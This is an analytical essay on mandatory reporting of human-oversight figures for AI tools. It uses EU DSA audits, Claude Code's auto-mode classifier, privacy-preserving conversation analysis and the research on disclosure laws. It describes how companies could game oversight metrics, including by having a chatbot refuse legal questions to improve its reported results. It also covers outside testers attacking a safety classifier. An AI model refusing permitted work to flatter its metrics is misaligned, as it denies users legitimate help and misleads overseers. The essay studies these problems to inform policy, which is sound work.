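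At least one investigation does cover the database. The case the Commission opened against Meta in April 2024 included a suspected breach of the duty to file statements of reasons, according to the list of articles in EU Reporter's *Digital Services Act*. The case has since moved forward on other points. In November 2026, Meta made commitments about how users report illegal content and challenge decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). In December, the Commission issued preliminary findings about how Meta assessed and reduced the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

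These choices fit the Commission's wider focus on risk assessments, children's safety and platform design, which Sarah K (2026) identifies in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. Putting grooming and dangerous products ahead of badly completed spreadsheets seems reasonable, but companies can see those priorities too. X went 52 days without filing statements and has not been fined for it.

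The German office fined Facebook over a report, but only a year after its publication, and the dispute lasted at least two more years. If an AI regulator moved at that speed, a developer could replace its product several times before anyone settled whether a figure it had reported about user oversight was right.

### What carries over to oversight figures

Facebook's complaint form is probably the most useful precedent for AI. The company changed what its report showed by deciding where users could click, and an AI developer has at least as much control over its screens. Suppose a law requires developers to report how often users approve "permission prompts". A developer could include risky actions in a plan that the user accepts once, so that the remaining prompts would be mostly routine. The approval rate would rise without any change in how carefully users check. The law would do better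 to define which decisions count, such as every point where a user could stop an action, whatever the screen looks like.

A second record of the same decisions would help outsiders find mistakes. A regulator could request a sample of entries from Claude Code's permission logs, without any code or messages, and recalculate the published rate. The DSA database similarly describes moderation decisions without identifying the users. A second record would let the regulator confirm how many times people clicked yes, but not whether they read the prompt first.

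YouTube's figures show the risk of requiring a single percentage. An approval rate, like accuracy, mostly reflects the harmless cases. The DSA template shows that a law can also require the detection rate, though someone must first establish which items were bad. Platforms can have reviewers label a sample of posts. Measuring detection by AI users would require tests with deliberately inserted errors, or experts who grade a sample of the outputs users accepted. The rules would also have to specify how to draw the sample, or one company's 95% and another's 0.15% could again measure different things.

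Other parts of the precedent fit AI less well. A platform reports on its own conduct and knows whether it deleted a post, whereas an AI developer would be reporting on its users' checking, much of which it can't see. If Facebook's detection rate is poor, it can improve its software or hire more moderators, but an AI developer can't make users read its prompts, even if it improves them.

Statements of reasons also tell uploaders why a video was removed. Uploaders have a right to that explanation, so the platform would have to write it even if no public database existed, and they can notice when it is false. Nobody receives a comparable notice when a programmer approves a command, so a public record of approvals would need its own justification and would lack a recipient who could notice false entries.

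In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the DSA. The Commission puts its monthly users in the EU at 159.1 million. OpenAI will therefore have to publish reports under the rules for the largest services. Those rules cover how OpenAI moderates content, but they don't require it to report how often people check what ChatGPT tells them.

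## Could oversight figures be compared across companies and checked by outsiders?

### Why the company with more careful users can look worse

Suppose two AI companies each publish the share of sessions in which users reviewed the output. Company A reports 63% and company B reports 71%, so B's users seem more careful. Splitting the sessions by task reverses the result. (All the figures are invented.)

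| | A: share of sessions | A: reviewed | B: share of sessions | B: reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Legal work | 10% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All sessions | 100% | 63% | 100% | 71% |

A's users review a larger share of both their coding and their legal work than B's users do. A looks worse overall because 90% of its sessions are coding, which users of both companies review less often than legal work. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A regulator can correct for it by applying the same mix of tasks to both companies. If half the sessions were coding and half were legal work, A would score 75% and B 65%.

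Usage varies enough by task to affect comparisons between companies. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rated how far users directed the work in 249,834 Claude.ai conversations. Claude worked with little or no human input in 58.7% of conversations about creating presentations, but in only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. The ratings cover who leads the work, not who checks it, but checking probably varies by task too.

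The correction only works if companies sort tasks in the same way. One company's legal sessions might mostly concern parking fines, while another's mostly concern mergers. Users also differ between companies, and within one company over time. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's February study. Newer users turn on full auto-approve less often, so an influx of them lowers the average auto-approve rate even if nobody changes a setting.

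Differences in labelling software can also make companies' reported figures differ. Suppose users at two companies review 80% of sessions, but one company's classifier recognises 90% of those reviews and the other's recognises 70%. The companies would report 72% and 56%. To detect this, a regulator could make every company run its classifier on the same set of labelled conversations and publish the score.

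Oversight figures also use different units. Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, while the company's published 7% interruption rate is a share of chats. Anthropic reports that at one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block by Claude Code's classifier. These percentages can't be ranked, because a chat or session can include many actions. If a classifier had an independent 4% chance of blocking each action, a session with ten reviewed actions would have a 34% chance of at least one block. Cursor users may also not notice a block, because the agent first gets an explanation and can often find a safer way to continue.

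### How a new default breaks the series

Even one company's figures may not be comparable from one quarter to the next. When Anthropic previewed auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code by default prompted users to approve every file change and shell command (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026)). On 14 August, an automated check replaced those prompts as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

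The change didn't reach everyone at once. People who had pinned a default kept it, and some who had chosen another mode got a one-time prompt with the option to switch. Auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for those who used Claude Code through the API or another company's cloud, though Anthropic planned to make it their default soon afterwards. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its other apps the following week. An average for the second half of 2026 would therefore combine data gathered under different settings, in proportions that changed over those months.

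Suppose that 1,000 actions in July lead to 300 prompts, of which users refuse nine. The approval rate is 97%. In September, the classifier handles nearly all of the same 1,000 actions, and users see only ten prompts, mostly in sessions where the classifier has already blocked something. They refuse three, so the approval rate is 70%. It looks as if users have become ten times as likely to object, but they have made fewer refusals and the prompts they see are a different selection. (These counts are invented too. If the remaining prompts were mostly routine, the rate could rise instead.)

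A user's own rules also work differently in the two modes, so the same settings file can produce different prompts. For example, auto mode sets aside rules that let any Python command run and restores them when the user switches back.

Anthropic could mark the break in its data and publish separate figures for each mode. That would help, but most people who still approve actions by hand after August have chosen to, or work for an employer that has, and they may be more careful than those who switched. It would be better to leave a small random group of new users on the old default for a few months and publish both rates. But Anthropic considers the old default less safe, so it would be exposing that group to extra risk just to collect this data.

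Daily figures would at least make it easy to see when such a break happened. An economic report Anthropic (2026) published in June used a system that samples some conversations every day, whereas the AI Fluency Index covered one week. A developer that already samples daily could also report on fixed dates instead of choosing a week that makes it look good.

### What a developer can't see

A developer can follow whole sessions in its own product, but through its API it sees only separate requests and can't always tell whether they led to real actions. In the February study, Anthropic couldn't determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered were carried out, and it thought many apparent data thefts were security tests.

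When a developer releases a model for download, other organisations can run it on their own computers. The developer then normally sees neither the outputs nor what anybody did with them.

A company's oversight figures depend partly on how it distributes its models. A developer with popular apps could report on a large share of its model's use, while one that mainly releases models for download could report only on use of any chatbot it runs itself. If hospitals and banks prefer to run the downloaded model on their own servers, the figures would leave out some of the users with the strictest review procedures. Developers could state what share of total use their figures cover, but nobody knows the total for a downloadable model.

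### How to count conversations without reading them

To check an approval rate, an outsider needs only the record of clicks. Figures about checking in chats are harder to verify, because the evidence is private text. Anthropic's tool for this problem, originally called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, lets a model read the conversations so that people don't have to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describe how it works:

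1. The tool draws a random sample of conversations.
2. Claude reads each one and answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the user asked for a source. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
3. Software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It sorts open-ended answers into groups with similar meanings, and Claude writes a title and description for each group.
4. The tool drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
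5. Claude reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information.

Analysts see the titles, descriptions and counts, but not the conversations. In 2024, analysing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49, so computing costs wouldn't prevent a company from reporting every quarter.

Accuracy is a more serious problem. The tool identified the right category for 94% of 19,476 artificial chats with known topics. But recognising a topic is easier than judging behaviour, and Anthropic warns that the original tests didn't cover questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt. It says nobody should cite the published accuracy figures to support results on those questions. Deciding whether a user checked an answer also means judging behaviour, so the tool would need a separate test for that.

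Small changes in a question can alter the result. Claude will answer a question even when a conversation contains little evidence, so if it is asked "How did the user check this output?" with no option for "didn't check", it will tend to find a check in every chat. If the categories aren't fixed in advance, two runs on the same data will also sort the conversations differently, and an auditor who repeated the analysis would get different numbers even if the company had been completely honest. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and a reporting law would need them for the same reason.

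### What the small groups hide

Dropping small groups protects people whose conversations might identify them, but it also removes rare uses. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from these summaries, gives the example of dropping groups with fewer than 50 chats.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool isn't useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about changing the dose of a dangerous medicine, and the user never checks the answer. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 of these, too few to appear as a separate group, so the tool would drop them or merge them with other conversations. If the company handled 100 million conversations a month, about 10,000 people would be changing doses on unchecked advice, and they would be missing from the report. (The frequencies are invented.)

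A larger sample would solve the problem in this case. A million conversations would include about 100 on the medicine, and the analysis would cost less than $500 at 2024 prices. A larger sample wouldn't help if all 100 came from a handful of accounts, because the tool also requires a minimum number of users.

The minimum also applies to overlaps between groups. For example, a regulator might want to know how often people accept high-stakes legal advice without questioning it. The groups for legal advice and unquestioned answers could both be large, but their overlap could still fall below the minimum.

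Anthropic can examine rare cases when it uses the tool for safety investigations, because it turns off the minimum group sizes and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff have this access. A regulator could therefore ask a developer to search internally for specified high-risk cases and publish only the total. That would reveal more than the public version of the tool does, but outsiders would have to trust that the developer had searched properly.

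In 2026, before releasing a dataset, Anthropic had specialists at Imperial College London test its privacy by attacking it. In two weeks they failed to identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description contained distinctive phrases. Anthropic treated this as a warning rather than a breach, and plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, which will make the data safer but also hide more rare uses.

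### What three outside teams learned about Claude

Those data came from a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai, while METR studied Claude Code. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. If so, nobody has yet been able to run the same analyses on ChatGPT's or Gemini's logs, which would be the first step in comparing companies.

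The researchers set the questions. Anthropic helped phrase them for the tool, and its legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions. The researchers saw only group descriptions and counts, not conversations. The pilot included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, so it left out many of the workplaces where careful review matters most.

Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work for user privacy, information that might help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The teams could publish findings that Anthropic disliked. In Stanford's data, Anthropic altered or removed 1.9% of the open-ended groups, which covered 4.28% of conversations. Anthropic says it withheld only descriptions of how people got around its safeguards and left in most other evidence of misuse. It also removed one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected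 that the wording had produced misleading groups. That decision may well have been right, but outsiders can't check it against the conversations.

Only Shao and colleagues at Stanford, whose paper appeared in November, have published detailed findings on how people supervise Claude. They found that the user led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, and that 56% of the tasks they could rate were consequential or high-stakes, meaning that mistakes would affect other people, be hard to undo or cost a lot.

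The 56% figure covers only conversations that had a task with clear stakes. About a third of all conversations had no such task, so consequential and high-stakes work made up about 37% of the total. Anthropic's own summary of the study says that "over half of Claude conversations" involved consequential tasks. The summary omitted the qualification even though the companies and researchers in this pilot had every reason to be careful.

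The findings on what users did with Claude's output are harder to interpret. The share of conversations in which people mainly used the output unchanged fell from 21% for the least important tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones. The share in which they mainly reworked it rose from 46% to 60% for consequential tasks, but fell to 52% for high-stakes ones. At the same time, the share in which they mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%.

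Shao and colleagues interpret this last change in two ways. In their results, they describe it as users scrutinising the output most closely before relying on it. In their conclusion, they warn that less reworking and criticism might weaken human oversight "precisely where it matters most". Either interpretation is possible, because somebody who asks Claude to explain a contract clause may be testing the advice or learning it in order to follow it. Both cases get the same label, and a company that had to report the figure would probably choose the more favourable interpretation.

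The team tested the labels only lightly. They compared Claude's labels with human ones on ten public conversations per question, found 56% agreement, and rewrote the questions until the labels matched on those same ten. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 75%. They also ran the questions on 10,000 more public conversations, but this run could show only that the labels were spread across the categories, not that they were correct. They couldn't check any label against the Claude conversations.

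Oxford's early results concern how people feel while using Claude. In that research, users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed, so pushing back doesn't always mean catching an error. METR's early results concern the time that coding agents save.

Outsiders controlled the questions in the pilot but had no way to verify the answers, because Anthropic drew the samples, ran its own model on them and reviewed the output. An auditor could test more of this process without reading private chats. For example, the auditor could write several thousand artificial conversations in which some users check the answer and others don't, then see whether the developer's system labels them correctly. The auditor could also test the system on real chats from people who had agreed to share them, though these volunteers may not be typical.

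### What compulsory audits have delivered

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year (Article 37). The company commissions and pays for the audit, and must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The auditor can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

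*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) analysed the first 19 audit reports, which appeared in late 2024. Auditors found material inaccuracies in nearly every platform's transparency disclosures. This improved on the audit that Meta had commissioned voluntarily, which reported none.

The audits had weaknesses too. Most relied heavily on the platforms' own documents and processes. Few systematically compared a platform's transparency report with its entries in the public database, a comparison that later exposed large discrepancies. The reports didn't cover a standard period, which made it almost impossible to compare platforms. According to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), auditors also did limited testing and failed to set audit criteria, the standards for judging a company. If the law didn't define "reviewed", an auditor of oversight figures would also lack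 a standard, and could confirm only that the company had applied its own definition.

An audit can also be wrong. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reviewed the company's internal processes and concluded that X gave researchers the access to public data that the DSA requires. The Commission disagreed in its preliminary findings and later fined X partly over researchers' access.

FTI was the toughest auditor on other subjects. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that it was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on how a platform assessed and reduced risks to society. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the second round instead. BDO followed guidance from an industry group and gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. An AI developer that chose and paid its own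 auditor could also replace one that gave negative conclusions.

Summaries of the audits also depend on what is counted. In the second round, 19 platforms received negative opinions and only one, Stripchat, received a fully positive one, according to the magazine Compact (2026). KPMG (2026), one of the audit firms, reports that only 6% of opinions were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. The figures probably differ because KPMG counts opinions on individual duties, while a single failure can make a platform's overall opinion negative. A developer that counted the same way could report a 94% pass rate despite a serious fault in its oversight figures.

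### How researchers get platform data in Europe

Article 40 of the DSA lets outside researchers request internal data from large platforms. They must belong to a research institution, study risks to society that the law covers, and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). They must also disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. National regulators, not the platforms, decide who qualifies.

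Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the process opened (European Commission (2026)). No researcher had obtained data by then, a Commission official said in Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*.

One team applied for data from TikTok on the first day, 28 October 2025. Two of its members had taken part in an earlier pilot that discussed the procedure at length. On 19 February, the team learned that it had failed five of the seven conditions. The regulator found, among other things, that the team hadn't proved its members' status or shown in enough detail that they were independent of commercial interests (DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026)).

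Anthropic's pilot was much faster, partly because Anthropic picked three groups it already knew and trusted and skipped the open applications that slow down access under Article 40. The partnerships began in February 2026, and by August the teams had data and early results. Even so, Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run by its own standards, and hasn't decided how far it can expand the program. Anthropic can also turn away a team whose questions it doesn't like, whereas TikTok can't choose which researchers qualify under Article 40.

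## How would companies, users and readers respond to a reporting duty?

Publishing accurate figures on user oversight achieves little unless somebody acts on them. No law has yet required an AI company to publish such figures, so the evidence on how people would respond comes from other fields, including food hygiene and heart surgery.

### How disclosure is supposed to work

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe how a disclosure law works in six steps: (1) the law requires companies to publish new information, (2) the companies publish it, (3) readers notice and weigh it, (4) readers change what they do, (5) the companies notice that change, and (6) the companies respond. For example, a hospital might read that doctors catch more wrong answers with one AI system than with another, and buy the better one. The company that lost the sale might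 then redesign its product.

Readers use new information only if it helps them get something they want, reaches them when they are deciding, and is easy to understand. A fuel economy sticker on a new car meets all three conditions. A half-yearly report on user oversight would do less well, because a programmer who is about to approve a command won't stop to look up how often other people approve one. The programmer also may not have chosen the tool. Fung and colleagues found that labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact, partly because workers had little choice about where to work.

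Readers with more power may get more out of the figures. US banks have had to disclose their mortgage lending since 1975, and they now break it down by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Few borrowers needed to read the data for it to work, because advocacy groups used it to build public cases against particular banks and regulators consulted it when banks wanted to merge. Fung and colleagues rate this system as highly effective. They also found that companies sometimes act before the figures are published, as when manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures came out.

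Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, are much more pessimistic. They found several hundred disclosure requirements in the statutes of three US states, on subjects from payday loans to dog breeding, and surveyed the research on whether such rules help people decide. They concluded that the rules usually fail. A rule works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies assemble and present it honestly, and people find, understand and use it, and these rarely all happen together. In a later summary, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

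A reviewer in The Regulatory Review replied that the two overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. But even scholars who see promise in disclosure are cautious about it. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied 18 disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* and concluded that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mainly concerned with standard information given to people facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a mortgage or an operation. Their argument would be very strong against a law that showed detection rates to users, who already get more prompts than they read. It is weaker against a report for regulators, researchers and large customers, who have the time and expertise to use it. Their warning that disclosure can drive out better regulation applies to both kinds of disclosure. A legislature that makes AI companies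 publish approval rates may feel it has dealt with human oversight, even if no product has become safer.

### Restaurant grades and heart surgery

In 1997, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it. Hygiene improved, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. Fung and colleagues rated the grades as highly effective too, based on this evidence.

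In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with better data, and their results cast serious doubt on the health effect. Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced, and illness also fell in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. If researchers could misjudge the standard success story for 16 years, a government should be slow to credit an AI reporting law with any improvement that follows it.

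The best-known failure of public reporting comes from heart surgery. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass operations in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can notice things when they examine a patient that aren't in any database. A surgeon could therefore improve their score by turning away patients who were more ill than the data showed.

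Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this with national data on elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They measured how ill bypass patients had been before they entered hospital, and compared the trend in the two states with the trend elsewhere:

effect of the report cards = change in New York and Pennsylvania − change in other states

A negative result could mean that surgeons moved towards healthier patients, or that elderly people with heart disease in those two states had become healthier. To distinguish between the two, the researchers made the same comparison for heart attack patients. Heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals can't choose who arrives with one.

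Dranove and colleagues found that report cards shifted surgery from sicker patients to healthier ones. The report cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals, and the number of bypass operations rose. But costs also rose, and patients' health got worse, especially among the most ill. In an earlier survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

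Other researchers had credited New York's report card with dramatic improvements in care, but most had looked only at patients who had the operation. An invented example shows why that can mislead. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are fairly healthy and 200 are very ill. Surgery carries a 2% risk of death for the fairly healthy and a 10% risk for the very ill, but 20% of the very ill die without it.

| | Surgeons operate on everyone | Surgeons turn away the very ill |
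|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the fairly healthy | 16 | 16 |
| Deaths among the very ill | 20 | 40 |
| Published death rate for surgery | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Total deaths | 36 | 56 |

The published rate falls by almost half while 20 more people die.

Dranove and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run and mention anecdotal evidence that hospitals took steps to improve. Their method also assumes that nothing else changed in the two states that would affect heart patients differently. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reviews later work suggesting that report cards change both the quality of care and the choice of patients only when they are public. A confidential report to a regulator might therefore produce less gaming but also less improvement.

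### Would readers understand the numbers?

The press has already badly misreported one measure of user oversight. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (2026) found that users questioned Claude's reasoning 3.1 percentage points less often when it made something like a document. An Indian news story, ThePrint's *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* (2026), reported that difference as the share of users who ask questions.

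If users questioned Claude in, say, 20% of ordinary conversations, a 3.1-point drop would mean they questioned it in 16.9% of conversations where it made a document. Readers of the story would think the share was 3.1%. ThePrint made the same mistake with the 5.2-point gap in spotting missing context. It also reported that the most common sign of fluency was "argumentative" use, where Anthropic had written "augmentative".

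Anthropic's text made the first mistake easier to make because it gave the gap between two percentages without giving the percentages themselves. A required report could prevent that by stating both. Headlines that present a correlation as a cause, such as The Decoder's *Polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors*, are harder to prevent.

Misreadings of disclosed data matter because companies respond to them. When US factories had to disclose their toxic emissions in pounds, many journalists treated pounds as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters". According to Fung and colleagues, this encouraged managers to cut the total weight of chemicals instead of the risk to people nearby.

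An approval rate is harder to interpret than pounds of pollution, because readers can't be sure whether a higher or lower rate is better. Some companies might advertise a high rate as a sign of trust, and others might hide it.

### How much checking is enough?

Checking everything isn't a realistic standard. In October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, reported that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the breakdown:

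| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who read for 40 hours a week would get through about 9% of the output, and even reading for all 168 hours would not be enough to finish it. If Anthropic reported that its engineers had reviewed all of it, the figure could only be a count of clicks.

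The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is probably too fast for code. But nobody needs to read everything an agent writes on the way to a result, and a good automated test can replace a lot of reading. Anthropic's staff also use agents far more heavily than most people do, and no other AI company appears to have published a comparable figure. So the hours are a poor guide to what an ordinary office could manage, but they show that people have to choose what to check.

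A simple rule for choosing is to check an output when the expected benefit is greater than the cost of the time:

expected benefit = chance of an error × chance that the user catches it × damage if nobody does

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, a user who checks an output catches 60% of errors, and each error costs $500. A check is then worth $6 on average, so spending $10 worth of time on it would be a waste. If an error costs $50,000, the same check is worth $600. The right review rate therefore depends on the task, and a company whose users check 20% of outputs may have better oversight than one whose users check 60%, if the 20% are the outputs where errors would be most costly.

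Users may not settle on the right level of checking by themselves. Checking takes their time, while the damage from an error may fall on a customer or a patient, so they have a reason to check too little. They may also be bad at judging which outputs are risky, and the agents give them little help. One Anthropic engineer complained that agents sound equally concerned about trivial and serious problems, as if opening a juice box mattered as much as a bleeding finger.

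Companies have reasons to want less checking. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the "bottleneck", but Hochstein points out that they never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits an hour for a careful answer may cost the company very little.

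Staff have responded by managing agents instead of reading everything. This work, which includes building tools to monitor the agents, rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive Claude sessions. Some have one agent review another's output. A metric that counted only human approvals would leave out these methods, even where they work better than a tired person reading line by line.

### What companies and users could do to the figures

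The easiest way for a company to raise its reported review rate is to add a click. If users read 400 of every 1,000 documents before downloading them, the company could add a box that says "I have reviewed this" and block the download until the user ticks it. The reported rate would rise from 40% to 100%, but users would still read only 400 of every 1,000 documents. If each tick took three seconds, 100 million ticks a day would also take up more than 80,000 hours of users' time.

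A company could also change its reported approval rate by choosing which requests to count. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans. If a company counted both as "requests for approval", a report covering 900 prompts and 100 plans would contain 66 rejections. The approval rate would then be 93.4%, compared with 97% for prompts alone. Facebook was similarly selective when it publicised its proactive rate but not its estimate of how much hate speech it removed. Some manufacturers reduced their reported toxic emissions by changing how they estimated them.

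Developers could improve their reported results by turning away difficult tasks, much as hospitals could by turning away sick patients. A developer whose users rarely catch errors in legal advice could raise the share of errors its users catch by making its chatbot refuse legal questions, or by moving those questions to a product that the law doesn't cover. Whether people were better off would depend on where they took their questions next, and some would take them to a system with no reporting at all.

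If the law covers only data that a company already holds, the company can avoid reporting by no longer collecting it. For example, it could keep permission logs on the customer's own computer and truthfully say that this protects privacy. Regulators would have trouble telling whether the company did this to protect privacy or to avoid reporting.

Users can distort the figures as well. An employer who sees a published average might set a target for its own staff, such as requiring programmers to reject at least 5% of requests. Programmers could meet the target by refusing a few harmless commands, which the agent would then propose again. And if people read that an automated check catches most dangerous commands, they may pay less attention to the commands it lets through. Both responses are guesses, but planning for them would take little effort.

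A duty could also lead to better products. A company could stop asking about routine commands, show which files a command would delete, and make risky requests look different from safe ones. Whether it does so depends largely on the metric. A company can raise an approval rate or a review rate by adding clicks or changing definitions, which takes less work than a redesign. A better approval prompt may be the easiest way to raise a detection rate from a seeded-error test, provided that someone else chooses the errors. A company that wrote its own test could plant errors that are easy to catch.

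### Two readings of Anthropic's August post

Anthropic's post of 7 August 2026 is the closest thing to a real case of a company responding to its own oversight figures. A week after reporting that testers had caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, the company began making auto mode the default.

On a favourable reading, this is how measurement should work. The company tested a safeguard that many people relied on, found that it was weak, published the embarrassing result and replaced the safeguard. Anthropic's reported figures support that decision. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring both approvals would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, while keeping all those interruptions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the classifier and published how often they got through. On one set of artificial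 attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements.

A sceptic could point out that the figures made users look bad and the new product look good. Anthropic had commercial reasons to want the change. It says that auto mode lets Claude work unattended for longer, and that teams using it produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), though teams that were already productive may have adopted it first. Fung and colleagues observe that companies volunteer good news about themselves but need a law to make them reveal bad news. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it would have published the test if the testers had caught 90% of the commands.

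The comparison supporting the decision was also limited because Anthropic tested the classifier only against the existing prompts. The testers caught more dangerous commands early in a session than after 50 prompts, so asking less often might have helped. But Anthropic reported no test of showing people fewer prompts, or of prompts that spell out what a command will destroy.

Both readings can be true, and a commercial motive doesn't make the 13.6% wrong. But the sceptical reading seems stronger as an argument about reporting, because the favourable one shows the value of measuring, which Anthropic could have done in private. Publication gave outsiders the chance to object, for instance to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier let through. A fixed duty would also require Anthropic to report later results. Currently, if auto mode starts letting through more harmful actions in 2027,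 Anthropic can decide whether to tell anyone.

### Who gets the blame?

Suppose a programmer approves an AI agent's script that turns out to wipe a customer's database, and the log records the time and the word "accept". The company that built the agent can say that a human authorised the action. It can also say that the programmer probably didn't check the script, because users are known to approve nearly everything.

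The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the person nearest to an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the blamed person similarly protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Years of reliable automation had left the pilots with little practice for that moment, which is easy to overlook when blaming them.

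Published oversight figures could make this worse. They describe what users did, so a reader who sees only an approval rate can't tell how often the agent was wrong, how many prompts it produced or what those prompts showed. A developer might also cite the figures when writing contracts that make customers responsible for reviewing every action.

But the programmer could use the same figures in their own defence. Approving a dangerous command looks less careless when 910 of 1,053 professional testers did the same. The prompt is then the more likely cause, and the company can no longer say that it didn't expect such mistakes. Anthropic drew roughly this conclusion in its post, where it criticised prompts for placing "the review burden on users" and didn't accuse the users of negligence.

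How readers interpret oversight figures depends on what else the report includes. If it gives the agent's error rate, the number of prompts in a typical session, and the share of errors users catch after the first prompt and after the fiftieth, readers can see how much the design requires of users. If it gives only the approval rate, readers will mostly see that users click yes.

When auto mode's classifier lets a command through, the log contains no approval click for which the programmer could be blamed. But Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so after a disaster the programmer may have to explain why they didn't.

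## What does the law already require, and could it require this?

The EU's AI Act probably comes closest to regulating how carefully people check AI outputs. It requires human oversight of some systems and names automation bias as a danger, but it doesn't make anyone publish how often people catch errors.

The EU AI Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that scores loan applicants, ranks job candidates or serves as a safety component in a medical device. A general coding tool like Claude Code usually falls outside that category. The Act's duties for deployers also don't apply to people using AI in a purely personal activity, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at home has no duty under the Act to check the answer.

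### What the AI Act requires of a bank and its supplier

Suppose a bank buys an AI system to score loan applications. Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, the supplier, which the Act calls the provider, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Loan officers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret a score, override it and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. But the article doesn't require the supplier to measure whether officers over-rely on the scores. The supplier could provide a warning, training and an override button without finding out whether officers use the button.

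The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's own duties. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If those logs record what each officer decided, the bank can calculate how often officers override the scores, but Article 26 doesn't require it to calculate or publish that rate.

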